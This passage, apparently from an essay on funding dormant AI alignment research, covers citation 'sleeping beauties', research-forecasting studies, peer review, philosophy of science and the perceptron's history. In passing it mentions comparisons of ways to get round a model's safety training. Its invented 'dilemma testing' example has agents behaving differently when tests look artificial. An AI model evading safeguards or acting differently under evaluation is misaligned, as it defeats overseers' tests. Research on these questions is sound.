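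They searched Scopus, a database of 73 million papers, and kept the 5% with the most citations for their field and year. They then took the 1% of these with the highest beauty coefficients, which left 36,847 sleepers. For each sleeper, they chose as its prince the paper published within five years of the awakening that later authors most often cited together with the sleeper. They divided the whole citation network into fields, each a cluster of papers that cite one another heavily, using only the links that existed when the prince came out. About 29% of princes came from a different field than their sleeper, whereas 38% of randomly chosen citations from the same years crossed between fields.

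Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group measured. Ke and colleagues counted all of a sleeper's eventual citations, whereas Miura and colleagues looked only at the link between the sleeper and its prince. A prince from a nearby field can bring an old paper to readers in distant fields. In one of Miura and colleagues' examples, the sleeper is a 1974 paper on the glow of a jellyfish, and the prince is a 1996 paper on brighter versions of the jellyfish's fluorescent protein. The two papers' fields already had close ties, but the protein later became a common tool in genetic engineering.

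The rule for choosing the prince may also explain some of the gap between 29% and 38%. Papers that authors often cite together tend to be about the same subject, so the rule favours princes from the sleeper's own field, while the random citations were not selected this way. The rule is also uncertain in individual cases. When Miura and colleagues checked their method against 16 pairs from earlier studies, it found ten of the sleepers but matched the accepted prince for only four.

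Pairs that crossed between fields often brought those fields together. About half belonged to a single field by 2020, compared with about a quarter of the random citations that had crossed fields. This fits the earlier evidence that some ideas return as part of a combination.

Miura and colleagues also tested whether a citation between two fields that rarely cite each other could signal that the older paper was about to awaken. It could not, because citations from princes, the papers that wake sleepers, had almost the same distribution of rarity as random citations. They concluded that there is no easy way to narrow down where awakenings will occur. However, they tested only the position of papers in the citation network, and some of their own cases have obvious causes outside it. Coronavirus research had more sleepers than any other field. A 2008 paper on how the SARS virus affects the brains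 of mice had 26 citations up to 2019 and 306 soon afterwards because of the pandemic, which a classifier using only citations could not have predicted.

The typical length of sleep does not help set a date either. The average gap between sleeper and prince was about 28 years, in data covering only about 50 years. When Miura and colleagues shortened the dataset, the average gap also shrank, staying near half the period covered.

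Dey and colleagues found that the sleepers they examined were usually general methods, and that the princes extended them or found a use for them. One sleeper was a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden events behind a signal. Its prince was a tutorial on speech recognition from around 1990. For impact measures, the prince might be a widely read guide to training language-model agents that includes an impact penalty as a step. A forecaster can watch for such a guide, but the revival may already have started by the time it appears.

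### Predicting which topics will become popular

Predictions about topics have scored better. In *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) mapped 37,960 concepts in optics and quantum physics. Two concepts are linked if they appear together in a paper's title or abstract, and each link carries the citations of the papers that made it. They trained a neural network on pairs that were unlinked in 2016 to predict which would gain many citations by 2019. They then tested it on 10 million pairs that were unlinked in 2019, checking its predictions against what had happened by 2022. This is a fairer test than Dey and colleagues' because the network learned only from years before the period it was predicting.

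They scored it by AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. If a model gives three eventual successes scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failures 0.5 and 0.1, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Gu and Krenn's network scored about 0.95 at predicting which concept pairs would collect at least 100 citations.

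AUC doesn't depend on how rare successes are, so a high value can coexist with very low precision. In a version of the task with a threshold of ten citations, the AUC was 0.94, and the network could identify 83% of the successes while wrongly flagging 10% of the failures. If one pair in 1,000 were a success, fewer than 1% of the flagged pairs would be successes. The top of the ranking, which matters most to a funder who can back only a few ideas, is much better than this suggests. The average pair received 0.029 citations, and the pairs that the network ranked highest received more than a thousand times as many.

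Most of the forecasting skill, however, comes from predicting whether anyone will study two concepts together at all. One of the 141 features, a measure of how much the concepts' existing links overlap, reached an AUC of 0.89 alone. When Gu and Krenn tested only pairs that researchers later combined, separating those that would get at least 100 citations from those that would get five or fewer, the AUC fell to about 0.67. It fell even though they left out the pairs in between, which are the hardest to classify.

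The network predicts popularity, and a popular method may not work. It might forecast that papers combining "impact penalty" and "language-model agent" will collect 100 citations. That forecast could come true because the penalty makes agents safer, because it fails in an interesting way, or because agents are fashionable and papers about them get cited regardless of their results.

Gu and Krenn's test covers only concepts that nobody has yet studied together, so it also leaves out the simplest kind of revival, a return to the original work. Researchers have already linked "impact measure" and "side effect", for example, so new work on that link would not count. The test would apply if researchers combined the old idea with a new subject for the first time.

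### Expert judgement

Funders usually rely on experts, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has decades of records on how well this works. Its review panels rank each application against others, and a lower percentile is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, which suggests that the panels had some ability to predict later success. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents.

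*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Its AUC for identifying the more cited half was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, it would have funded 58% of the grants in the more cited half. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

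The two results are consistent. Grants in the top 2% did attract more citations than the rest, and the larger analysis also included grants with much worse scores, which panels seem able to recognise. Any predictor looks weaker when tested only within a group it was used to select. But a funder that can afford only half of the good proposals has to choose within that narrow range of scores. *Registered report protocol* quotes a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance", partly because reviewers of the same application often disagree.

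For dormant directions, this suggests using experts to discard hopeless ideas and giving less weight to how they rank the rest. The NIH results may even overstate how well reviewers would predict success in dormant fields, since most medical applicants propose work in active fields, where reviewers know the recent findings. A field that people left five years ago may have few such reviewers, and some of them will have left because they thought it was hopeless.

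Experts do better when the question is narrow and has a clear answer. In a prediction market on replications, researchers trade contracts that pay out if a repeat of a published experiment finds the same effect, so the price can be read as the probability that the finding will replicate. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four such projects from the social and behavioural sciences, covering 103 findings. Roughly half of the findings replicated, and the markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly.

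A replication market resembles a forecast of whether an old alignment result would still hold on a current model, but it is much less like a forecast of whether a dormant direction will revive. Traders in a replication market can see a finished study, including its sample size and the strength of its result, and they know that somebody will repeat it. In a market on a dormant direction, the main uncertainty may be whether anyone will work on it again.

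### Language models as forecasters of experiments

Since 2025, several groups have asked language models to predict the results of AI experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of competing ideas from the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting round a model's safety training. The models had to predict which idea had done better on most benchmarks. Ordinary models did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 new pairs.

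They also compared it with experts on 45 pairs from five topics in language processing, one of which was alignment. The model got 29 pairs right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five specialists got 22 (48.9%), so luck could account for a good part of the gap. The specialists spent only about nine minutes on each pair. On unpublished ideas, the model's accuracy was 63.6%, which is probably a better guide than 77% to its value for a funder.

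*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training on past outcomes also helped a much smaller model, raising its score on a similar task from 20% to 77%. Random guessing between two ideas would score 50%, so the initial 20% must partly reflect something other than poor foresight.

More recent models need less special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, then ran the modified programs. To get mixed outcomes, they told the models to aim for an improvement in half of the cases and a worse result in the other half. Five current models then predicted the new scores for the 269 changes with usable results. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of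 the score change 82% of the time. Some of this success may come from recognising which changes were meant to worsen the results, although many changes had the opposite of the intended effect.

Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the real changes (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, choosing its top-ranked idea would bring about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. All five models underestimated large changes, and Opus 5.5 predicted about 60% of the true size on average. This is a serious weakness when looking for neglected ideas, since the hope is usually to find a rare large success. Performance also varied greatly by task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

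Language models predict the results of AI experiments much better when they are shown records of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, such as training a small language model or making a trained one run faster. They scored predictions by how well the predicted order of results matched the real order, with 1 for a perfect match. Showing the model past results from the same setting raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison, results from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. In one setting they tried 13 models, and the weakest model predicted better with records than the strongest did without them.

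If the same holds for alignment, the field's habit of abandoning work without saying why makes later results measurably harder to predict. A model that could read a hundred short accounts of failed impact penalties would probably predict the next attempt's result better than a more capable model that could not. Records can also mislead when conditions have changed. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The target program already used a version of it, and the change made things worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly, even without records. Old alignment results can mislead in the same way, since the systems they came from may differ from current ones in a way that matters.

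*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests prediction as one part of "research taste". Models read a description of an AI experiment, along with earlier results from the same project, and predict the experiment's score. Across 1,173 experiments, models have closed half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by about October 2030.

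In the main part of *TasteVal*, a model designs a series of experiments to solve a given problem while a separate AI agent runs them. Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human expert with less than half the computing time. But the researchers had chosen the problems and supplied a fast, reliable measure of progress. When they withheld the measure on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, became about half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Alignment researchers often work without such a measure. For example, people still dispute the definition of "large side effects" needed to judge whether an agent has avoided them.

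A funder also needs to know when to trust a forecast. *SciPredict* (2026) covers predictions of the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models were right 14–26% of the time and human experts about 20%, but the experts were much better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. This suggests asking experts which obstacles they can judge without an experiment and funding pilot tests for the others.

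### The task closest to forecasting a revival

These experiment forecasts are all about what happens when someone tries an idea, so they are relevant to whether a direction would succeed. They are most useful once someone has turned the direction into a specific experiment, such as the comparison suggested earlier between agents trained with an impact penalty and agents only told to ask first.

Forecasting a revival means predicting what researchers will choose to work on. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In 624 trials across 52 topics, models received a community's papers up to a certain date and proposed up to five ideas that the community would pursue next. A second model compared the proposals with later papers. The four general-purpose models tested were GPT-4.1 and three small open models,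 all well behind the current best. Summarising the earlier papers first improved the forecasts of all four.

Two of the small models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, scored higher than GPT-4.1. Their forecasts were also broader, and a broad forecast, whether from a model or a person, is easier to match with some later paper. Li, Tang and colleagues could not determine how much of the models' advantage came from this breadth.

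Even a precise version of their test would mostly reward a model for extending current trends, since most research continues what came just before. A model could score well without predicting the return of any abandoned idea. A proper test would take directions that were dormant at some past date, have models estimate the probability that each would return within a few years, and score every estimate, including those for directions that stayed dormant. The models' training data would have to end before that date, because later data might reveal what happened.

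It would still not show whether a grant makes a difference. The NIH records can't show this either, because they cover only funded grants. Gu and Krenn's network and the replication markets were not designed to test it. A funder could begin to find out by randomly choosing which to fund among dormant directions that look equally promising, then comparing the funded directions with the rest.

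## What philosophers of science say about reviving a programme

Forecasters use a research direction's past to predict its future. Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued about what in that past would justify scientists in abandoning the direction or returning to it. They mostly had physics and chemistry in mind, and they disagree with one another, but each of their accounts has implications for how to interpret a lull.

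### Lakatos's test of progress

Karl Popper held that scientists should say in advance which result would refute a theory, and give up the theory if they get that result. Imre Lakatos thought this rule would have made scientists abandon some of the best theories in history. When Newton published his theory of gravity, for example, astronomers already knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos therefore proposed judging a whole series of related theories, which he called a research programme.

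Every programme has a hard core, a few claims that its researchers have decided not to give up. In Newton's programme these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A programme also has a protective belt of other assumptions, which in Newton's case included how the atmosphere bends light and which planets exist. When a prediction fails, researchers change assumptions in the belt and keep the core.

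They also have a rough plan for developing the belt, called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, orbiting a fixed sun. He then let the sun and planet move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with spheres, and eventually included the planets' pull on one another. He must have known that the first versions were false. Most of these changes came from the plan, and he made them before looking closely at where the predictions failed.

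Lakatos calls a programme progressive if each new version predicts something new and, at least now and then, observation confirms one of these predictions. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict when a comet would return, and it came back on time some seventy years later. A programme is degenerating if its researchers only explain facts that are already known, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos also counts a programme as degenerating if its new predictions come from a series of ad hoc fixes rather than a coherent plan.

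Alignment directions are often proposals for building something, so Lakatos's test needs some adapting. The hard core of impact measures might be the claim that a penalty on drastic change can make up for an incomplete description of the task. The protective belt would then include the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a world in which the agent did nothing, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may afterwards put it back, because the vase would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step, which left the hard core unchanged. By Lakatos's test, their change was progress only if the new penalty also worked in situations its designers had not considered.

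During a lull no new versions appear, so the lull itself is not degeneration. A forecaster applying the test has to examine the last versions before the work stopped. But a programme can fall further behind while nobody is working on it if a rival keeps predicting facts it can't explain, since each of those facts is another problem for anyone who returns.

Lakatos also gives reasons to expect quiet periods in sound programmes. The kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, seemed to lag behind its rival for decades, until Einstein and Smoluchowski used it in 1905 to explain the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. Setbacks lead some scientists to leave for programmes that happen to offer "cheaper successes" at the time. TurnTrout's move from shard theory to steering vectors looks somewhat like this.

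### Prout's hypothesis, from 1815 to isotopes

One of Lakatos's cases is a programme that many chemists gave up and physicists later revived. In 1815 the physician William Prout argued anonymously that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, on a scale where hydrogen weighs 1. The underlying idea was that every atom is made of hydrogen atoms. Some measured weights did not fit, such as chlorine's, which is about 35.5.

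Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and set out to overturn the accepted methods of purifying chemicals. They had a good deal of success, but some weights still did not fit the hypothesis. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the hypothesis was without foundation. Another chemist, Marignac, replied that the methods might be imperfect even if Stas's experiments were exact. James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas, arguing that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, chemists would be able to separate them, and they could not. In 1886 William Crookes suggested that some of the accepted atomic weights were only averages, but the theories he built on this idea failed.

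After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school found the mistake, which was the assumption that chemical methods could separate any two different elements. Atoms can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still have different weights, and only physical methods will separate them. Chlorine has roughly three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, which gives an average of (3 × 35 + 37)/4 = 35.5. The hypothesis came back in a modified form, in which atomic nuclei consist of protons and neutrons and have weights that are close to whole numbers but not exactly whole.

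Lakatos concludes that there was never a rational reason to eliminate Prout's programme, but that doesn't mean it needed more money. He describes the discovery that revived it as a side-result of work in a "distant" programme, and says that Prout's followers never dreamt of building, for instance, centrifuges to separate elements. A foundation that had backed them in 1870 would probably have paid for more exact measurements of average atomic weights. Frederick Soddy, one of the physicists and chemists who solved the problem, compared such measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty. Prout's idea turned out to be largely right, yet a grant during the lull might have achieved almost nothing. Neural networks also owed much of their return to developments outside the field.

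The case should be treated with some care as history, because Lakatos admits in a footnote that he told it as it ought rationally to have gone. The real Prout denied that there were any exceptions and thought that chlorine weighed exactly 36. Schindler, in *Beyond footnotes*, defends Lakatos's general views on using history as more reasonable than their reputation. Even so, Lakatos picked Prout because the programme recovered, so the case can't show how often such programmes recover.

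### The dispute over a time limit

According to Lakatos, a scientist can rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards. Paul Feyerabend replied in *Consolations for the Specialist* that what looks like degeneration may be the start of a much longer advance, so Lakatos's standard for judging programmes is a "verbal ornament" unless it comes with a time limit. But Lakatos had argued against Popper that scientists should not give up too early, and the same argument works against any deadline. Feyerabend asks, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" For example, a forty-year limit on Prout's programme, starting from Stas's verdict in 1860, would have run out a decade too soon.

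Lakatos answered, in a note first published in 1971, by separating judging a programme's record from telling people what to do about it. He says that playing a risky game is perfectly rational and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Scientists may therefore stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it has done. The scores of the rival sides, he writes, "must be recorded and publicly displayed at all times".

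He then adds that this gives less licence than it seems to, because people can mostly persist only in private. He says journal editors should refuse their papers, and "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* reports that he answered Feyerabend by declining to advise scientists or grant-giving agencies at all. That fits his distinction between judgement and advice, but it is hard to reconcile with this passage, which says what editors and foundations should do. In a footnote, Lakatos softens the passage by saying that such decisions take common sense, may be controversial, and must be open to appeal.

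The reply gives funders some advice, but it doesn't escape the objection. If every foundation refused money as soon as a programme was degenerating, the permission to persist would be of little use to anyone who needs a salary or a computing budget. A foundation that wanted to leave room for a comeback would again have to decide how long to wait. How much harm the refusal does depends on who is likely to solve the programme's problem. Prout's followers would have lost little, since the answer came from physicists working on something else. But if only a direction's own researchers care about its obstacle, refusing them money could end its chance of revival.

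His reason for the refusal also suggests an exception for proposals that make a new, risky prediction. He expects papers from a degenerating programme to contain either solemn restatements of the old position or verbal adjustments that absorb the contrary evidence, and such a proposal contains neither. A poor record need not settle the matter for a funder, who, unlike an editor, judges work that has not been done yet. The public score is the most useful part of the reply, since alignment research keeps few such records.

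In one case, a careful prediction by the people who knew Lakatos's method best soon failed. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that the programme attributing group differences in average IQ to environment was degenerating compared with its hereditary rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that IQ scores had risen greatly between generations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but that this one was embarrassing.

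Feyerabend trusted the verdicts of scientific communities even less. He wrote that most scientists may change their minds because the young can't be bothered to follow their elders, or because an influential figure died without leaving a strong school behind. On his view, a lull is mainly evidence about the people who left. In an introduction he added later to *Against Method* (Feyerabend, 1975), he also rejects the argument that a procedure deserves no money because it is "non-scientific". He thinks successful research has no common method, so funders should examine each project in detail. This advice is sensible for a funder with ten proposals, but it is less helpful when there are five hundred, or when all ten look reasonable on close examination.

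### Pursuing an idea without accepting it

Much of this dispute is about when to reject a programme, by which Lakatos means deciding to stop working on it. Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), made the dispute easier to discuss by separating acceptance from pursuit. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or at least relying on it, while pursuing it means working on it to see what it can do. A scientist can reasonably do either without the other.

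Laudan scores research traditions by the problems they solve, weighted by importance, minus the problems they leave unsolved or create. He says scientists should accept the tradition with the highest score, and that it is always rational to pursue one that is making faster progress than its rivals. In an invented example, an old tradition has a score of 40 but has gained only one point in the past five years, while a new tradition has a score of six, all gained in the past two years. A scientist should accept the old tradition but has good reason to pursue the new one. Laudan says Galileo's physics was once in the new tradition's position, solving far fewer problems than Aristotle's.

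The rate is hard to apply to a dormant direction, because a direction that nobody works on solves no problems, however good it is. A fairer measure is how many problems it solved per researcher in the years before it went quiet. If that figure was falling while people were still working hard, the later silence is consistent with a real loss of promise. If it was high when the researchers left, the silence reflects where they went much more than any loss of promise. Early rates can also mislead, since researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. Laudan's rule gives a reason to pursue the tradition with the fastest progress, but it doesn't forbid work on a slower one.

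More recent philosophers discuss an idea's pursuit-worthiness, which is whether it merits further work now, true or not. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer, in *Epistemic Justification in the Context of Pursuit* (2014), base it on how coherent a theory is or could become. In their view, a young theory can be worth pursuing despite gaps and even contradictions, but it should already explain something significant, and its supporters should have a plausible way of working on its problems.

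In another paper, Šešelja and Straßer apply these ideas to stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than a thousand people and found no spiral bacteria. Most researchers then lost interest in the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and earlier researchers using a silver stain had seen them. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a spiral bacterium caused most ulcers. The thirty years of neglect had provided almost no further evidence against the theory beyond Palmer's flawed study. A funder who finds a similar lull should look for the study that people cite as the reason for stopping, and check whether its method could have detected the effect.

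In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (2022), Will Fleisher describes reasons to work on a theory that aren't evidence that it is true, which he calls inquisitive reasons. For example, if a theory is easy to test or suggests new experiments, working on it is likely to help inquiry succeed. A funder could therefore think that an old direction has only a 5% chance of success and still pay for a cheap test of it. A lull in work on the direction might justify lowering that estimate, but it doesn't make the test more expensive or its result less informative.

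Jamie Shaw is more sceptical. In *On the Very Idea of Pursuitworthiness* (2022), he draws on Feyerabend to question whether anyone is entitled to demand even minimal criteria for which ideas are worth pursuing, because it is so hard to foresee where an idea will lead. In an earlier paper, *Feyerabend's Well-Ordered Science*, he defends allocating some research funding by lottery. His case is supported by evidence that NIH reviewers do poorly when they try to tell the better applications apart.

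But some research is more predictable than other research, and forecasters have predicted the results of individual experiments fairly well. Criteria of pursuit-worthiness are therefore easier to defend when a funder uses them to judge a direction's next experiment than when a funder uses them to judge its whole future.

### Premature discoveries and lost answers

Some ideas never become active enough to have a record of progress. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent calls a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example is the 1944 finding by Oswald Avery and colleagues that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Biologists knew of it, but many believed that DNA contained its four components in equal amounts, and they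 could not see how such a monotonous molecule could carry a message. Geneticists made much more use of the idea after chemists found that the proportions vary between species.

On Stent's account, a research direction may be ignored from the start simply because a step is missing. The definition is useful because a forecaster can try to write the steps down. If one of them required a language model that could read instructions, that step is now available. If nobody can name the missing step, the forecaster has little to watch for.

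A premature idea can still be false, though. Stent's examples from his own time included reports that trained animals could pass memories to untrained ones through extracts containing nucleic acids. Other laboratories had trouble repeating those experiments, and the idea never recovered. The definition also doesn't fit directions such as impact measures, whose purpose other researchers saw at once.

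Thomas Kuhn identified a different kind of loss in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared achievement from which they learn which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. When they change paradigms, they can lose answers as well as gain them. Before Lavoisier, chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that escapes from things as they burn. They thought all metals contained it, which explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. The new chemistry explained burning far better but for a long time could not explain this resemblance. Feyerabend recalls that he and Kuhn had agreed, before the book came out, that a better theory could fail to deal with problems its predecessor had answered precisely.

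When many researchers leave one programme for another, that is evidence that the new work looked better overall, but the new work may still not do everything the old work did. The two have to be compared question by question. Even if telling an agent to ask before taking drastic actions can replace most of what impact measures were for, the agent still has to recognise which actions are drastic, and the older work tried to measure that. If that problem still matters, a funder has a reason to reopen it, though not necessarily with the old formula.

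### Whether to keep abandoned systems alive

Hasok Chang goes further than Kuhn and argues that scientists should keep some defeated systems going. In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), he claims that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early. If some had kept working on it, he suggests, science might have reached ideas about chemical energy and electrons sooner. (Metals do share something that makes them alike, as phlogiston theory held, namely electrons that move freely.) He sees two kinds of benefit in having several systems at once. Each can serve as insurance in case the others fail, or do a job that the others do badly. The systems can also compete with and borrow from one another.

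The claim about electrons is speculative because nobody can rerun the history of chemistry, but Chang has a more modest case that people can check. Scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries reported that water can boil at noticeably different temperatures depending on the vessel and on how much air is dissolved in the water. Most textbooks later left this out. With some glassware and a good deal of reading, Chang repeated the old experiments and found that the reports were right.

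Chang treats a lull as evidence that a community chose one system, but as very weak evidence that the others could produce nothing more. The same argument could be used to protect almost any abandoned idea, including the many that were rightly abandoned. No field has the resources to keep all of them going, and how much effort to leave on the less promising option is a question for formal models of divided research effort. In practice, Chang's argument best supports cheap ways of keeping an idea alive, such as updating old code to run on current models or paying one person to maintain the skills.

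P. Kyle Stanford gives a reason to think that too few alternatives survive on their own. In *Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science*, he argues that scientific communities have become more conservative in three stages. Science became a profession in the nineteenth century, governments began funding most of it through peer-reviewed grants after the Second World War, and some of it then grew into very large projects. A gentleman scientist such as Darwin could spend decades on an unpopular theory, whereas a modern researcher has to persuade colleagues trained in the accepted view every few years. Stanford's evidence is mostly about incentives and institutions, so it makes it plausible that the search for alternatives has narrowed but doesn't measure by how much.

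His worry affects how much weight a forecaster should give to the number of people who left. Suppose a researcher is twice as likely to leave a hopeless direction as a sound one. If ten researchers leave, each on their own judgement, the odds that the direction is hopeless rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten leave because one funder changed its priorities, and that funder's judgement is no better than a single researcher's, the odds only double. So it helps to find out how many separate decisions led to the departures before treating them as evidence.

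### One dormant direction, several verdicts

An invented alignment direction, "dilemma testing", shows where these accounts part. Its core claim is that the choices an AI agent makes between conflicting goals in small artificial worlds reveal which goals it will favour in real work. Its plan is to make the worlds steadily larger and more realistic. This is its record:

| Year | Researchers | New predictions | Confirmed | Assumptions added after a failure |
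|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2021 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2023–2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programme ran into trouble in 2021 because more capable agents behaved differently when a test world looked artificial. By 2023 everyone had left to work on monitoring language models. A funder now receives two proposals. In the first, a former member asks for three months' pay to build test worlds from records of ordinary office work, and predicts that an agent's choices there will match its choices on real tasks at least 70% of the time. In the second, a larger group asks for three years' pay for five people to resume the old programme.

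Lakatos would ignore the last row of the table and look at the two before it, which show degeneration. Under his rule, the funder should refuse the three-year proposal. Taken literally, the rule also excludes the pilot test, even though the pilot would test a new prediction that follows from the original plan, and his reason for refusing money doesn't apply to the pilot.

Laudan's rule compares the rates at which programmes are solving problems. If we count each confirmed prediction as a solved problem, dilemma testing solved 0.4 problems per researcher in both 2019 and 2020, and none after that. If monitoring now solves 0.2, Laudan would have a reason to pursue it, even though dilemma testing's earlier rate was higher. He would have no such reason to pursue dilemma testing unless it started solving problems again as a result of the pilot.

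Šešelja and Straßer's criteria favour the pilot because it has a plausible way of dealing with how artificial the worlds look. They would favour the larger proposal only if it had one too. Fleisher's argument supports the pilot even if it is unlikely to succeed, since either result would be informative. Shaw and Feyerabend would not base the decision on the table. If both proposals were competently designed, Shaw might enter them in a lottery, so the five-person team could win.

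Stent's idea hardly helps here, because other researchers understood dilemma testing at once. Kuhn's point raises the question of whether anyone is still trying to predict what an agent would do before giving it real work. Dilemma testing was supposed to show this, whereas monitoring catches what the agent does. If nobody is trying to predict it now, the question deserves funding whatever happens to the old method. Chang would want someone to keep running the test worlds on current agents. Stanford's argument suggests that the funder should ask why the researchers left and get opinions from people outside the group that now works on monitoring.

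The accounts differ most if the pilot fails, say with a match of 50%, no better than guessing. Lakatos would record another failed prediction in the public score and refuse further money. Chang could still defend a small sum for upkeep. Feyerabend could again ask why the funder should not wait a little longer. But a funder only needs a time limit for its own money, and can set one without declaring the idea dead. It could announce before the pilot starts that it will stop funding the work if the match is below 60%, and publish the result so that another funder can disagree.

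## Three abandoned approaches that were tried again

Dilemma testing is an invented example, so we can't know how its pilot would have ended, but researchers have returned to three real approaches that most of their colleagues had abandoned. Research on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units, declined twice, yet these networks now underlie nearly all AI. Cold fusion, a supposed way of getting nuclear energy at room temperature, failed again when well-equipped laboratories retested it. Phage therapy, which treats infections with viruses that attack bacteria, is back in clinical trials, but no large trial has yet shown that it works.

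### The perceptron and its critics

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine funded by the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). The first version, the Mark 1, had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units with fixed wiring, and eight output units. An output unit fired if the weighted sum of its incoming signals exceeded a threshold, and the machine learned by adjusting the weights. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, the machine would find one in a finite number of steps.

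For some tasks there is no such setting. Suppose a unit has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and fires when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

A single unit fires when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should fire only when exactly one input is on. It must not fire when both are off, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed θ. But then their sum also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on. Adding a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. If w₁ and w₂ are 1, θ is 0.5, and the hidden unit subtracts 2 when both inputs are on, the total is 1 for a single input and 0 for two. The output unit then fires only in the first case.

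Researchers knew this by 1961, but they had no reliable rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people who had tried to find one. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford failed, and in the mid-1960s it turned to antennas, where its single-layer learning rule worked very well. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also failed, and as its money ran out, it switched to symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit symbols and rules. So two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their critique, *Perceptrons*, in 1969.

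Minsky and Papert studied perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each intermediate unit takes input from only a small part of the image. They proved that such a machine can't determine whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the whole image. To determine whether a figure is in one piece, the units must take input from more and more points as the image grows. They proved nothing about networks with more layers, but offered an "intuitive judgement" that the extension was "sterile" and called testing this judgement an important research problem.

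Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end, as Papert later acknowledged. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that more complex perceptrons were still mostly unexplored. But Rosenblatt had already lost most of his funding, and he died in a boating accident in 1971.

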